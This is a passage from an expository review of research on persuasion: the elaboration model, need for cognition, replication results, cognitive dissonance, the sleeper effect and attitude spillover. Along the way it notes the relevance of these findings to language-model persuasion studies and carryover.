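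Careful readers of a strong message may still hold their new attitude after a week only because they changed more to begin with. More of their change would then be left even if everyone's attitudes faded at the same rate. Petty and Cacioppo therefore state the prediction for people who have read the same message and changed equally, some by thinking and some through cues. To produce equal change, researchers write a message that contains both strong arguments and positive cues. The arguments should persuade people who think a lot about the message, and the cues should persuade those who don't.

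Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty used this design in 1992. *The effect of Need for Cognition on the stability of prejudiced attitudes* (Cárdaba, Briñol and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. People high and low in need for cognition saw an advertisement for a new product, and both groups liked the product about equally afterwards. Two days later, those high in need for cognition had kept more of their new attitude. The 1992 work also found that people with more motivation to think resisted a later opposing message better.

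Cárdaba and colleagues then tried the design on prejudice. They gave 76 students in Madrid either seven strong arguments in favor of South American immigrants, with prestigious sources and an encouraging title, or a message about swipe cards. On a nine-point scale, attitudes toward the immigrants averaged 6.07 after the pro-immigrant message and 5.03 after the swipe card message, and the size of this effect did not vary noticeably with need for cognition. Two days later, the effect remained among students high in need for cognition but was not detectable among those low in it.

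The theory predicts this result, but the study is small. Its statistics imply that only about 59 students were in the two-day follow-up analysis. Need for cognition is also a trait the students already had. Those who enjoy thinking might have better memories, or might have discussed immigration with friends during the two days, so the lasting change may not have come from how they read the message. Randomly assigning people to think more or less avoids this problem. Cárdaba and colleagues cite an earlier study of stereotypes, by Duane Wegener, Jason Clark and Petty, that compared high and low elaboration. Participants' judgments of a person were equally extreme in both conditions, but harder to change after more elaboration.

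### How much of the evidence is about behavior?

Briñol and Petty write that earlier research clearly shows that attitudes based on more thought predict intentions and behavior better, and they cite five studies. Much of that evidence is about intentions, not behavior. In the advertising experiment in *Central and Peripheral Routes* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983), attitudes toward a product were better predictors of people's intentions to buy it when the experimenters had led them to think more. A 1986 study found that political attitudes predicted voting intentions better among people high in need for cognition.

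Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. In *Involvement and Need for Cognition as Moderators of Beliefs-Attitude-Intention Consistency*, Verplanken (1989) surveyed 2,439 people in the Netherlands about generating electricity from nuclear energy and coal. Involvement and need for cognition both affected how closely people's intentions matched their attitudes. In the field experiment *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, need for cognition was related to how long attitudes lasted and how well they matched intentions.

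Intentions are a weak substitute for behavior here. Someone who has just rated a proposal highly can stay consistent by saying, on the same page, that they would sign a petition for it, which takes no effort. Signing one later takes time, effort, and an opportunity. Neither Haugtvedt and Petty's advertising experiment nor the immigration study compared what people did after an equal change in attitude, so there is less evidence for the claim about behavior than for the claim about persistence.

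A proper test would need a large sample. Suppose attitudes correlate .5 with a later act when people acquired them by thinking, and .3 when they acquired them through a cue. An experimenter would need about 275 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, even if both groups' attitudes had changed by the same amount and nobody dropped out.

### How well do the findings replicate?

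The best-tested part of the theory is the combined effect of argument strength and need for cognition. According to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, students high in need for cognition in the original 1983 experiment liked a proposed exam more when the arguments for it were strong than when they were weak. Argument strength made less difference to students low in need for cognition.

Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories repeated the same set of experiments, tried to reproduce this finding with 2,365 participants. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The theory depends on that gap being larger for people high in need for cognition, but it was not reliably larger for them.

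Petty and Cacioppo responded that features of the Many Labs procedure might have hidden the effect. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested some of these features in 2017 and found the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs one. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues then ran both procedures at nine sites with 1,219 people (*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, 2017). The revised procedure again produced the pattern, but the effect was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had found. It explained about 2.4 percent of the variation in attitudes that the other predictors did not explain.

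That figure looks small partly because of how it is expressed, as is often the case with interactions. If half the participants read strong arguments and half read weak ones, it means that the gap between strong and weak arguments is about 0.6 standard deviations wider for people one standard deviation above average in need for cognition than for people one standard deviation below. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.95. Ebersole and colleagues could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one, so it is still unclear whether the old procedure caused the earlier failure.

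Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis combined experiments that varied both the strength of arguments and, in different ways, how much people thought about them. It supported the prediction that argument strength matters more when people think more. If journals preferred positive results, though, the combined effect will be too large.

The effects reported in the classic work on elaboration are probably somewhat exaggerated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The attempts succeeded for 55.1 percent of the findings, or 49.3 percent when each paper counted equally. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was .25 in the original studies and .10 in the replications. The work on elaboration is older than these papers, so the figures don't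 show which of its findings would replicate. They do suggest, as a first guess, that a finding nobody has replicated has roughly even odds of replicating, with an effect less than half as large as originally reported. A study of 76 people has only about a 14 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .10.

The Many Labs project and the nine-site study tested how people respond to a message soon after reading it. Neither tested whether attitudes produced by thinking last longer or lead to more action, so they don't settle the question about the town's leaflet and poster.

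### Believing that one has thought hard

Petty and Cacioppo suggested that people gain confidence from noticing how much they have thought. If so, the impression of having thought hard might matter even when it is wrong. Jamie Barden and Petty tested this in 2008 by giving people false feedback about how much they had thought, while keeping the actual amount of thinking the same. Attitudes predicted intentions better among people who believed they had thought more. *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* (Lindenberger, 2025) and *Implications of Effort Put into Forming an Attitude for Resistance* (Echard, 2020) describe the outcome as intentions, although some other papers describe it as behavior.

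Requero, Briñol and colleagues (2020), in *Promoting healthy eating by enhancing the correspondence between attitudes and behavioral intentions*, looked for the same pattern without feedback. They asked 265 students in Madrid to list either good or bad points about taxing junk food, then to report their attitude, their intentions (such as signing a petition) and how much they had thought about the matter. Each extra point of attitude on a nine-point scale was associated with about 0.95 more points of intention among students who reported a lot of thinking, and about 0.69 among those who reported less.

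This is suggestive, but the students rated how much they had thought last, after reporting their attitude and intentions. Those whose answers matched may have inferred from the match that they had thought the matter through. Students who really had thought more would also have given high ratings, so it is hard to tell the two groups apart.

It is less clear whether the impression of having thought hard protects an attitude from attack. In Lindenberger's first experiment, with 180 students, some participants had to keep an abstract painting in mind while they read arguments for legal cannabis. They then took a quiz and were falsely told that they had scored two points above or below average. The feedback did not clearly affect how well they resisted a later message against cannabis. A second experiment, which varied actual and perceived thinking separately, found no clear benefit from either.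 Lindenberger notes that the manipulations may have been too weak.

In Echard's experiment, 173 students read about whether a fictitious country should join the European Union. Those who said they had thought more also said they were more attached to their opinion. But by the scoring Echard describes, they then moved further toward an opposing message. They might have been more favorable to begin with, which would have given them more room to move. In any case, a stated wish to keep an opinion is poor evidence that someone will keep it.

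### Are there really two routes?

Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson (1999) proposed a rival theory, the unimodel, in which there is only one route. They argue that an endorsement and an argument are both evidence, and that people reason from them in the same way. A person who thinks experts are usually right, and learns that an expert supports the exam, can conclude that the exam is a good idea. A person who thinks exams raise graduates' salaries, and wants a higher salary, reaches the same conclusion by a similar inference.

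They also objected to the standard experiment. Information about the source usually takes a line at the start, while the arguments come later and run for a page or more. People with little motivation might respond to the source information because it is short and easy, and ignore the arguments because they are long. If so, a long and complicated account of the source's qualifications should mainly influence people who are willing to think, and a single short argument at the start should influence people who aren't.

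Petty and his colleagues replied that they had never equated cues with sources or arguments with the text of a message. In the cigarette advertisement, for example, both the picture and the list can serve as either a cue or an argument. They also maintained that people sometimes process the same information in different ways, not just to different degrees. Counting twenty reasons, for instance, is a different activity from judging whether any of them is good.

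The prediction about lasting attitudes doesn't depend much on whether there is only one process, because people who take that process further should still end up with more reasons for their attitude and a better memory of them. The objection to the experiments is harder to dismiss, because a design that compares a short cue with a long argument can't separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of its length. This also matters for language models, because a page of argument takes up much more of the context window than a one-line appeal to authority.

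### Attitudes that follow from one's own acts

People can also change their attitudes to fit something they have done. Petty and Cacioppo treat some of this as peripheral persuasion, because a person who reasons "I bought it, so I must like it" hasn't examined the product. Leon Festinger instead proposed, in his theory of cognitive dissonance, that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs and may change the belief to remove the discomfort.

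In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then paid some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who got $20 (1.35 against −0.05, on a scale from −5 to 5). Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify the lie, while students who had lied for $1 could reduce their discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad. With 20 students in each group, the evidence was weak for such a surprising claim.

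Later researchers mostly asked people to write an essay against their own view, a method called induced compliance. They told some participants that they were free to refuse and gave others little choice. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change among those who feel free, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Researchers have since run a version of this experiment on the language model GPT-4o, so the reliability of the human result matters here.

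In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues tested whether writing an essay against one's own view changes attitudes, and whether having a choice about writing it increases the change. The study had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who wrote against their own view ended up closer to the position they had defended than people who wrote a neutral essay. But those given a high degree of choice did not change significantly more than those given little. Writing the essay therefore seems to affect attitudes, while the evidence that choice increases the effect, as dissonance theory predicts, is much weaker than textbooks suggest.

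Elaboration could account for the effect of writing. People defending a position have to think of arguments for it and have little reason to look for objections. In that case, writing the essay resembles the central route with a strong bias, and the new attitude should last for some time. Alternatively, participants might have answered the attitude question in line with what they had just written, without changing their minds much. Asking them again some days later, in a setting that doesn't remind them of the essay, would help to distinguish these explanations.

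## Does persuasion fade, last or grow after the message ends?

Most persuasion fades after the message ends. To measure how much is left, researchers need a comparison group that never got the message, because opinions also change for other reasons, such as what is in the news. The effect at any time is the gap between the two groups. Suppose a council mails out a leaflet about recycling. On the first day, readers score 60 and non-readers score 50, and a month later they score 57 and 53. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so 40 percent of the effect remains, although the readers' own scores fell by only 3 points.

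In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them. In the first study, talking to GPT-4o moved people's agreement with a political statement by roughly 10 points out of 100, compared with a control group. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of that effect remained, or about 4 points.

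Older experiments, mostly with short written messages and students, show a similar pattern. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined many of them in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. Messages that came with no information for or against their source moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations at first and by 0.34, about 60 percent as much, at a later test, typically two or three weeks afterwards.

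Two measurements don't show the shape of the decline. If the GPT-4o effect shrank by the same proportion every day, it would halve about every three weeks, and about 6 percent would be left after three months. But it may have dropped in the first few days and then leveled off, in which case most of those 4 points could last much longer. Testing on more dates would help distinguish these patterns. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes an experiment that tested the protection from a warning message immediately, after about 10 days and after about 30 days, with different people each time, which keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones.

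### The army films

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues studied the *Why We Fight* films, which the US Army showed to its soldiers. They asked for soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after a film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. The researchers called this a sleeper effect when they published it in 1949. One of their explanations was that soldiers had distrusted the source at first, then forgot it sooner than they forgot the content.

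Later researchers mostly studied messages with a discounting cue, information that gives people a reason to distrust the message, such as an unreliable source. In this sense, the sleeper effect is an increase over time in how much such a message has persuaded people.

The film study was weak evidence for the sleeper effect. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) pointed out in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* that Hovland and his colleagues had found the rise on only some of their opinion questions and gave no rule for predicting which ones. With enough questions, a few will show a rise by chance.

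### A real rise and an apparent one

Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s usually gave some people a message from a trusted source and others the same message from a distrusted one. After a few weeks the gap between the two groups had shrunk, and researchers began to call this a sleeper effect as well. But the gap can shrink without anybody becoming more persuaded, as these invented scores show:

| Group | Same day | Six weeks later | Change |
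|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Trusted source | 60 | 48 | −12 |
| Distrusted source, absolute sleeper effect | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Distrusted source, relative sleeper effect | 46 | 44 | −2 |
| Distrusted source, boomerang that wears off | 32 | 40 | +8 |

In an absolute sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time. In this example, it has no effect at first but raises agreement by 8 points six weeks later. In a relative sleeper effect, the trusted and distrusted messages both lose some of their effect, but the trusted one loses far more. Here, the distrusted message's effect falls from 6 points to 4 and the trusted message's effect falls from 20 to 8, so the gap between them shrinks from 14 points to 4.

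In the last row, the message first pushed people away from its position, and they later returned to what they would have thought without it, so the rise isn't a sleeper effect.

A comparison with a trusted source at both times can reveal a relative effect. Showing an absolute effect requires a no-message group at both times, to rule out an initial shift against the message that wears off and a general drift in opinion. A group that gets the message without any cue is also useful, because if the arguments don't persuade even that group, there is no hidden persuasion to emerge later.

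### Failures to find a rise

Gillig and Greenwald ran seven similar experiments with 656 people in all. Participants watched a videotaped message about health, such as one arguing against routine annual checkups. In some experiments, the distrusted version came from a "nature therapist" opposed to modern medicine. In others, it carried a warning that its content was not necessarily factual. Participants rated their agreement on a 15-point scale soon after the message and again 10 to 14 days later.

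Agreement with the distrusted message stayed flat. The seven experiments together had a 95 percent chance of detecting a true rise of half a point, so a rise of any practical size should have shown up. In the three experiments that also used a trusted source, agreement with the trusted message fell among people who had received no counterarguments beforehand, so the gap between the two messages narrowed, which is the familiar relative pattern. Gillig and Greenwald also reviewed earlier laboratory studies and found none with a statistically reliable rise. Yet about three quarters of the recent textbooks on their shelves described the sleeper effect as established.

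Capon and Hulbert (1973) had reached a similar view a year earlier in *The Sleeper Effect*. They found the effect only under restrictive conditions, in subgroups defined by personality.

### How to produce one

Charles Gruder and colleagues replied in 1978 that most of these studies could not have found an absolute effect. They listed four requirements for finding one. The message must be persuasive by itself, and the discounting cue must completely cancel that persuasion at first. People must then stop associating the cue with the message, and this must happen while the message still has some effect.

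In one experiment, students read an article against a four-day work week and underlined its main points, then read a note stating that the article's conclusion was false. They rated how trustworthy the source was before giving their own opinion. Some versions of the article also contained irritating phrases about what "any intelligent person" had to believe, which were meant to make readers resist.

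Kumkale and Albarracín report that opinion later rose by only 0.17 and 0.05 standard deviations with the two cues that had left a fair amount of persuasion in place at first (0.34 and 0.40), and by about 0.4 with the two that had removed nearly all of it. Gruder and his colleagues predicted this pattern, but part of it may be a statistical artifact, because if a group's first score is low by chance, the message will seem to have had little effect at first and a large one later. Gruder's other message, about turning at a red light, produced no rise.

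*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments seeking conditions that reliably produce the sleeper effect. The first 16 had 478 participants in total, who each saw dozens of short messages about invented brands or public policies on a computer within about an hour. The delay between a message and the question about it was at most 20 other screens.

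The first four experiments named the source, either the manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports*, at the top of the message. Agreement with the magazine's messages faded, and agreement with the manufacturer's did not rise. In the seventh, people learned the source two screens after the message, and agreement with the manufacturer's messages rose. But when Pratkanis and colleagues repeated that experiment almost exactly, the rise nearly vanished. They had slightly more success after adding two of Gruder's steps, in which people wrote down the best argument in each message and then rated the source's trustworthiness.

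All 16 experiments together included 26 tests, 13 with the cue after the message and 13 with it before or alongside. On the measure that Pratkanis and colleagues used, where 0.20 counts as a small effect, the average rise was 0.065 with the cue afterwards and −0.016 otherwise. Only five of the 26 tests were statistically significant, four of them with the cue afterwards.

The seventeenth experiment used Gruder's article and a real delay. Of the 400 students, 294 could be reached by telephone six weeks later, and their first answers had not differed noticeably from those of the students who dropped out. When the note came after the article, opposition to the four-day week started near the level of the no-message group and then rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. When the note came before the article, the article persuaded students somewhat at first, and opposition then declined slightly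 but not reliably. Opposition fell considerably among students who read the article without the note.

### Why the order might matter

The original explanation for the sleeper effect was that people forget who made an argument but remember the argument, so they lose their reason for resisting it. This doesn't explain why the cue discrediting the message should come last. It also implies that people who show the effect should be unable to name the source.

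Hovland and Walter Weiss tested this in 1951 and found that most people could still name the source. They therefore proposed dissociation, in which people remember both the argument and the source but no longer connect them when the topic comes up. If so, reminding people of the source should restore their distrust, and a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that it did. Dissociation doesn't predict a difference between early and late cues either, unless one also assumes that a late cue is easier to separate from the message.

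Pratkanis and colleagues suggested a third explanation, differential decay. They treat the message and the cue as two opposing messages whose effects add up and fade at different speeds. Suppose the arguments would raise agreement by 10 points and the warning would lower it by 10. Each week, the arguments keep 80 percent of their remaining effect and the warning keeps 50 percent of its own. After w weeks, the combined effect is

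10 × 0.8^w − 10 × 0.5^w.

This is 0 on the first day, 3.0 after one week, 3.9 after two, 3.5 after four and 1.6 after eight. Testing on the first day and at two weeks will therefore show a sleeper effect, while testing at two and eight weeks will show ordinary decay. Agreement in the sixteenth experiment followed roughly this pattern, rising over the shorter delays and then falling.

Differential decay predicts that the cue has to come last. In earlier experiments with two opposing messages, the first often had the more lasting influence, so a warning at the end should fade faster than the arguments before it. A warning at the start may also lead people to argue with the message as they read, permanently weakening it and tying it to the warning in memory. The explanation fits the experiments well, but Pratkanis and colleagues developed it after seeing that order mattered, so those experiments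 aren't an independent test of it.

Memory tests haven't settled whether forgetting explains the sleeper effect. After six weeks, only 8.4 percent of the students in the seventeenth experiment could recall what the note said, which fits that explanation. Kumkale and Albarracín found that the effect was larger in studies where fewer people remembered the cue, although only 11 data sets had the necessary figures. They also note that Hovland and Weiss, who abandoned the forgetting explanation because of a memory result, had pooled people who showed a sleeper effect with people who didn't, which makes that result hard to interpret. Someone who can't recall a source may still recognize it from a list, so failing to name it doesn't prove that the memory is gone.

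### What the experiments show together

Kumkale and Albarracín included studies that presented arguments with a discounting cue that worked as intended, measured persuasion at least twice afterwards, and reported enough statistics to calculate the change. This gave them 72 sets of data from 24 reports. They could use 12 of the 17 experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues. The typical group with a discounting cue had just 27 people, far too few to detect a small effect. The average changes between the first and the later test, in standard deviations, were:

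| Group | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Message without a cue | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| Discounting cue | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

On average, the third row shows only a relative sleeper effect, because people who had read nothing (the last row) moved by the same amount. Without the last row, the effect would look absolute.

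Results varied around the average. An absolute effect appeared when the cue came after the message and people had the ability and motivation to think about the arguments, which also make ordinary persuasion last. Kumkale and Albarracín judged ability and motivation from whether the message was repeated, whether the issue affected the participants and how much they already knew about it. When ability and motivation were high and the cue came last, opinion rose by about 0.25. In every other combination, the change was between −0.06 and about 0.1. Since opinion also rose by 0.08 in the no-message groups, the real gain is closer to 0.17.

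The result may hold only under narrower conditions than these. Only ten sets of data combined a late cue with an issue that affected the participants, and eight of those used the article against the four-day week or a shortened version of it, so the estimate may partly reflect something particular to that article. The type of cue could matter too. Notes that called the message false were followed by a rise of 0.22, while untrustworthy sources were followed by a rise of only 0.02. The notes always came after the message, but even when the source did too, the rise was only 0.09 and could have been due to chance.

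Another comparison in the same meta-analysis is probably more useful in practice. At first, people who received a discounting cue agreed with the message 0.31 standard deviations less than people who received the message alone. By the later test, the difference was 0.02, so the cue had stopped working, whether or not agreement had risen. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies this idea to warning labels on false news stories, where a reader may later remember the story without the label.

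### When the source outlasts the arguments

All three explanations assume that arguments last longer than information about their source. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, questioned this. People may remember that a politician seemed competent long after forgetting what the politician proposed. If so, a credible source with weak arguments should also become more persuasive over time, as people forget how weak the arguments were.

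In the first experiment, 215 students saw two advertisements for an invented party in a student election, one about its proposals and one about its candidates. Some students got strong proposals from unimpressive candidates, and others got weak proposals from impressive ones. One weak proposal was to put cameras in the registrar's office so that students could check the line from home. After giving a first opinion, each student answered questions about either the proposals or the candidates, then gave a second opinion about 45 minutes later. A second experiment with 74 students directed their attention while they read, by having them study one of the two advertisements more closely. The table shows how opinions changed on a scale from −5 to 5:

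| What students saw | Attention on | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals, credible candidates | Candidates | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Weak proposals, credible candidates | Proposals | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Strong proposals, weak candidates | Proposals | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Strong proposals, weak candidates | Candidates | −0.53 | +0.04 |

Opinion rose when students had concentrated on whichever part was favorable. The first experiment can't show that the delay caused this, because students answered questions between the two measurements, and spending several minutes rating good proposals could improve someone's opinion immediately. The second experiment avoids this problem, and first opinions didn't differ reliably between its groups, but each group had only 17 to 20 students. These students remembered more of what they had concentrated on, which fits the explanation.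 However, they took the memory test after giving their second opinion, so they may have recalled whatever supported it.

A third experiment, with a longer delay and a no-message group, gave students in Turkey weak arguments, attributed to a professor, for joining the European Union. A week later, support had risen by 0.44 points among those who had first rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness, but had hardly changed among those who hadn't (0.02) or who had read nothing (−0.09). The message had little clear effect at first, so this looks like an absolute sleeper effect in which the source's influence lasted longer than that of the arguments.

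Albarracín and colleagues also point out that time does nothing by itself, and that what matters is what happens to people's memory and attention in the meantime. That would explain why researchers have reported sleeper effects after less than an hour as well as after six weeks, and why Kumkale and Albarracín found no link between the length of the delay and the size of the effect. (It also means that a "delay" for a language model has to be defined by something other than the clock.)

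### Opinions, not actions

None of these studies measured whether people later behaved differently. In Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis, 56 percent of the data sets measured attitudes and the rest measured beliefs. Albarracín and colleagues asked students how they felt about voting for the party, but there was no election to vote in. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with political statements.

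A delayed effect on behavior would be hard to detect. With a correlation of about .4 between attitudes and behavior, a gain of 0.17 standard deviations in opinion would at best change behavior by about 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 3,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that change.

Behavior may also fade at a different rate from the attitude. A resident who orders a recycling bin the evening a leaflet arrives may still use it a year later, even if by then they are no more enthusiastic about recycling than their neighbors. Another may stay enthusiastic for months but stop recycling after moving to a building with no collection.

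## Does changing one attitude change attitudes and behavior on other matters?

A leaflet that makes residents keener on recycling might also change what they think about fuel taxes, or how much they drive. Such spillover is the closest human parallel to carryover in language models. People who favor recycling tend to favor other environmental measures, but we can't infer from this whether persuading someone about recycling would change their mind about fuel taxes.

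### Going together and moving together

The political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two kinds of constraint between attitudes in a 1964 essay on the opinions of ordinary voters. Static constraint is how well you can predict a person's other attitudes from one of them. Dynamic constraint is how likely a change in one attitude is to require, in the person's mind, a change in others.

Two attitudes can correlate without a change in one causing a change in the other, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose residents take their views on both recycling and fuel taxes from their party. The two views will correlate strongly, but a leaflet that changes somebody's view of recycling may not change their view of fuel taxes, because they never connected the two. Coppock and Green (2022) describe the reverse case in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* They imagine two attitudes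 that hardly correlate, and a message that raises one of them in everybody, which then raises the other by the same amount without strengthening the correlation.

Even static constraint is fairly weak among voters. Coppock and Green cite an estimate that only 20 to 40 percent of the American public hold opinions that fit together in this sense. *The structure of mass political belief systems* describes a similar result from Baldassarri and Goldberg, who found that 33 percent of American voters had views organized from left to right. Another 40 percent leaned one way on economic issues and the other way on social ones. The remaining 27 percent had views that were only loosely related.

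Some psychologists picture a belief system as a network of linked attitudes. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (2024) describes a version in which the links are causal, so a change in someone's view of the Democratic Party could change their view of abortion, and vice versa. Testing whether the links are causal requires an experiment.

### What such an experiment can establish

Coppock and Green describe the experiment with four variables: a message about issue A, a person's attitude on A, their attitude on another issue B, and their belief system, which nobody observes. The belief system could be a whole ideology or something narrower, such as concern for small businesses. They assume that nothing else in the graph affects who gets the message, that attitude A can affect attitude B but not the reverse, and that a belief system which affects one of the attitudes also affects the other.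 (Otherwise it would just be one of many separate influences on a single attitude.) That leaves five possible effects:

- message → belief system
- message → attitude A
- message → attitude B
- belief system → both attitudes
- attitude A → attitude B

Each of the five is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible graphs. Coppock and Green call attitudes dynamically constrained if the message changes them through the belief system.

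If the message changes attitude A but not attitude B, it can't have worked through the belief system, because any change there that affected A would also have affected B. Only three of the 32 graphs fit this result, and in all three the message affects A directly.

If both attitudes change, we can infer much less. In their supplementary materials (2020), Coppock and Green list 17 graphs that fit this result, and only eight of them have a path through the belief system. In the other nine, the message may affect attitude B directly, as when a leaflet about recycling also mentions exhaust fumes, or attitude A may affect attitude B without involving the belief system, which would still count as spillover.

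The conclusion we can draw when only A changes is also limited. Two effects on B could cancel out, or the average change in B could be zero because some people moved up and others moved down. No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how large an effect the data exclude.

### Four op-eds and sixteen questions

In Coppock and Green's first study, people either read one of four newspaper op-eds or were in a control group. All four op-eds took a libertarian position. One argued for funding transport through user fees instead of taxes, one by Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax, one proposed private insurance for veterans, and one defended Wall Street. Everyone then answered four questions on each topic, so each op-ed had four questions about its own topic and twelve about the others. A reader who drew the general lesson that government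 wastes money could have applied it to the other topics. Two of the topics shared a question about how many cents of each dollar the government spends inefficiently.

Coppock and Green ran the study on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, on members of Lucid, an online survey panel, and on an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Effects are in standard deviations:

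| Sample | People | Effect on target attitudes | Effect on non-target attitudes | Spillover ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 15%) |

Of the 48 effects on target attitudes, 39 were statistically significant, compared with nine of the 144 effects on non-target attitudes. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results in 144 tests, and none of the nine remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Coppock and Green questioned the elite sample again after 10 days, and the Mechanical Turk sample after 10 and 30 days. The op-eds still affected the target attitudes, and their effects on the other attitudes were still close to zero.

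The spillover ratio is the effect on non-target attitudes divided by the effect on target attitudes. It lets researchers compare messages of different strength, and they could calculate it for language models too. The ratio for the three samples combined is −1.7 percent, with an interval from −8 to 6 percent. Coppock and Green originally reported 1.4 percent and corrected it in *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022), The Journal of Politics 84(2)*. The calculation relies on random resampling, and repeated runs gave estimates from −5.1 to 0.4 percent, so the exact figure matters little.

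The correlations between answers give an estimate of how much spillover to expect. Among the elites, answers to questions on different topics correlated .22. If that whole correlation came from one attitude influencing another, the spillover ratio would be about 22 percent, which is just inside the interval for that sample. But answers to single questions are noisy, and even the elites' answers on the same topic correlated only .39. If the four questions on a topic all measure one attitude, the correlation between attitudes on different topics is more like .22 / .39 = .56, and a ratio of 56 percent is well outside the interval. The same calculation for Mechanical Turk gives an expected ratio of .06 / .30, or 20 percent, which is also outside its interval. Changing one attitude therefore seems to have changed others much less than the correlations between them would suggest, although the elite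 results are consistent with a moderate amount of spillover.

### Closer topics

The op-eds may have covered topics that few people connect. Coppock and Green next asked 1,087 people, and later another 2,954, whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question was about employers with deeply held religious convictions. The religious wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 in the replication. It had little effect on answers to four later questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer, even though answers to all five questions correlated between .3 and .7. Only one of the eight estimates was significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the first effect. People who had read the religious wording were about 4 percentage points less willing to excuse local officials from issuing marriage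 licenses to same-sex couples.

This is weaker evidence against spillover than it looks, because the extra words may have changed the question rather than anyone's attitude. Someone who already thinks a religious employer has a better case than other employers can say so when the question mentions religion, without gaining any new reason to favor school prayer.

The supplementary materials describe a similar experiment, in which people were less willing to spend money on "welfare" than on "aid to the poor". The two groups then gave nearly the same answers about Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. But people who had read "welfare" were also less supportive of the government reducing income differences, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale in the original sample and 0.12 in the replication. Coppock and Green treat these as null results because neither is statistically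 significant. The combined estimate is about 0.15 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.28. In standard deviations, that spillover would be about a tenth as large as the effect on the spending question.

Their third study used a graph of American income inequality designed by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White. Zooming in on the vertical axis made the rise look dramatic. The share of people who believed that inequality had risen dramatically went up by 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 in Coppock and Green's replication. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication. Again neither fall was significant, but together they average 0.10, with an interval from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.01. So a small effect on views of fairness is quite possible.

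People can also accept that inequality has risen and still think the system is fair, without contradiction. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) argues more generally that correcting people's factual beliefs may often fail to change their attitudes because those beliefs have little bearing on the attitudes. And Coppock and Green concede that the people easiest to persuade may be those whose attitudes are least connected. Someone with tightly linked views might reject the message altogether, so there would be no change to spread to other attitudes.

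Spillover between closely related topics seems to happen outside surveys. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed people's views on gay rights.

### Pointing out the connection

People may leave their other attitudes alone because they never think of them. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, an account of an experiment with 2,414 Americans, treats this as a matter of costs. Suppose a message has changed belief x, and y is a related belief, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving them inconsistent costs the person λ(x − y)², where λ is how much they dislike inconsistency. Searching their memory for related beliefs costs c × k, where k is the effort of an unprompted search and c falls below 1 when something points out the connection. They bring y into line with x only if

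λ(x − y)² > c × k.

With λ = 1 and k = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 carries a penalty of 0.04. This is smaller than the 0.1 penalty for an unprompted search, so the search isn't worthwhile. If a prompt lowers c to 0.3, the search penalty falls to 0.03 and the search becomes worthwhile. Because the gap is squared, the small changes that most messages produce are especially unlikely to spread.

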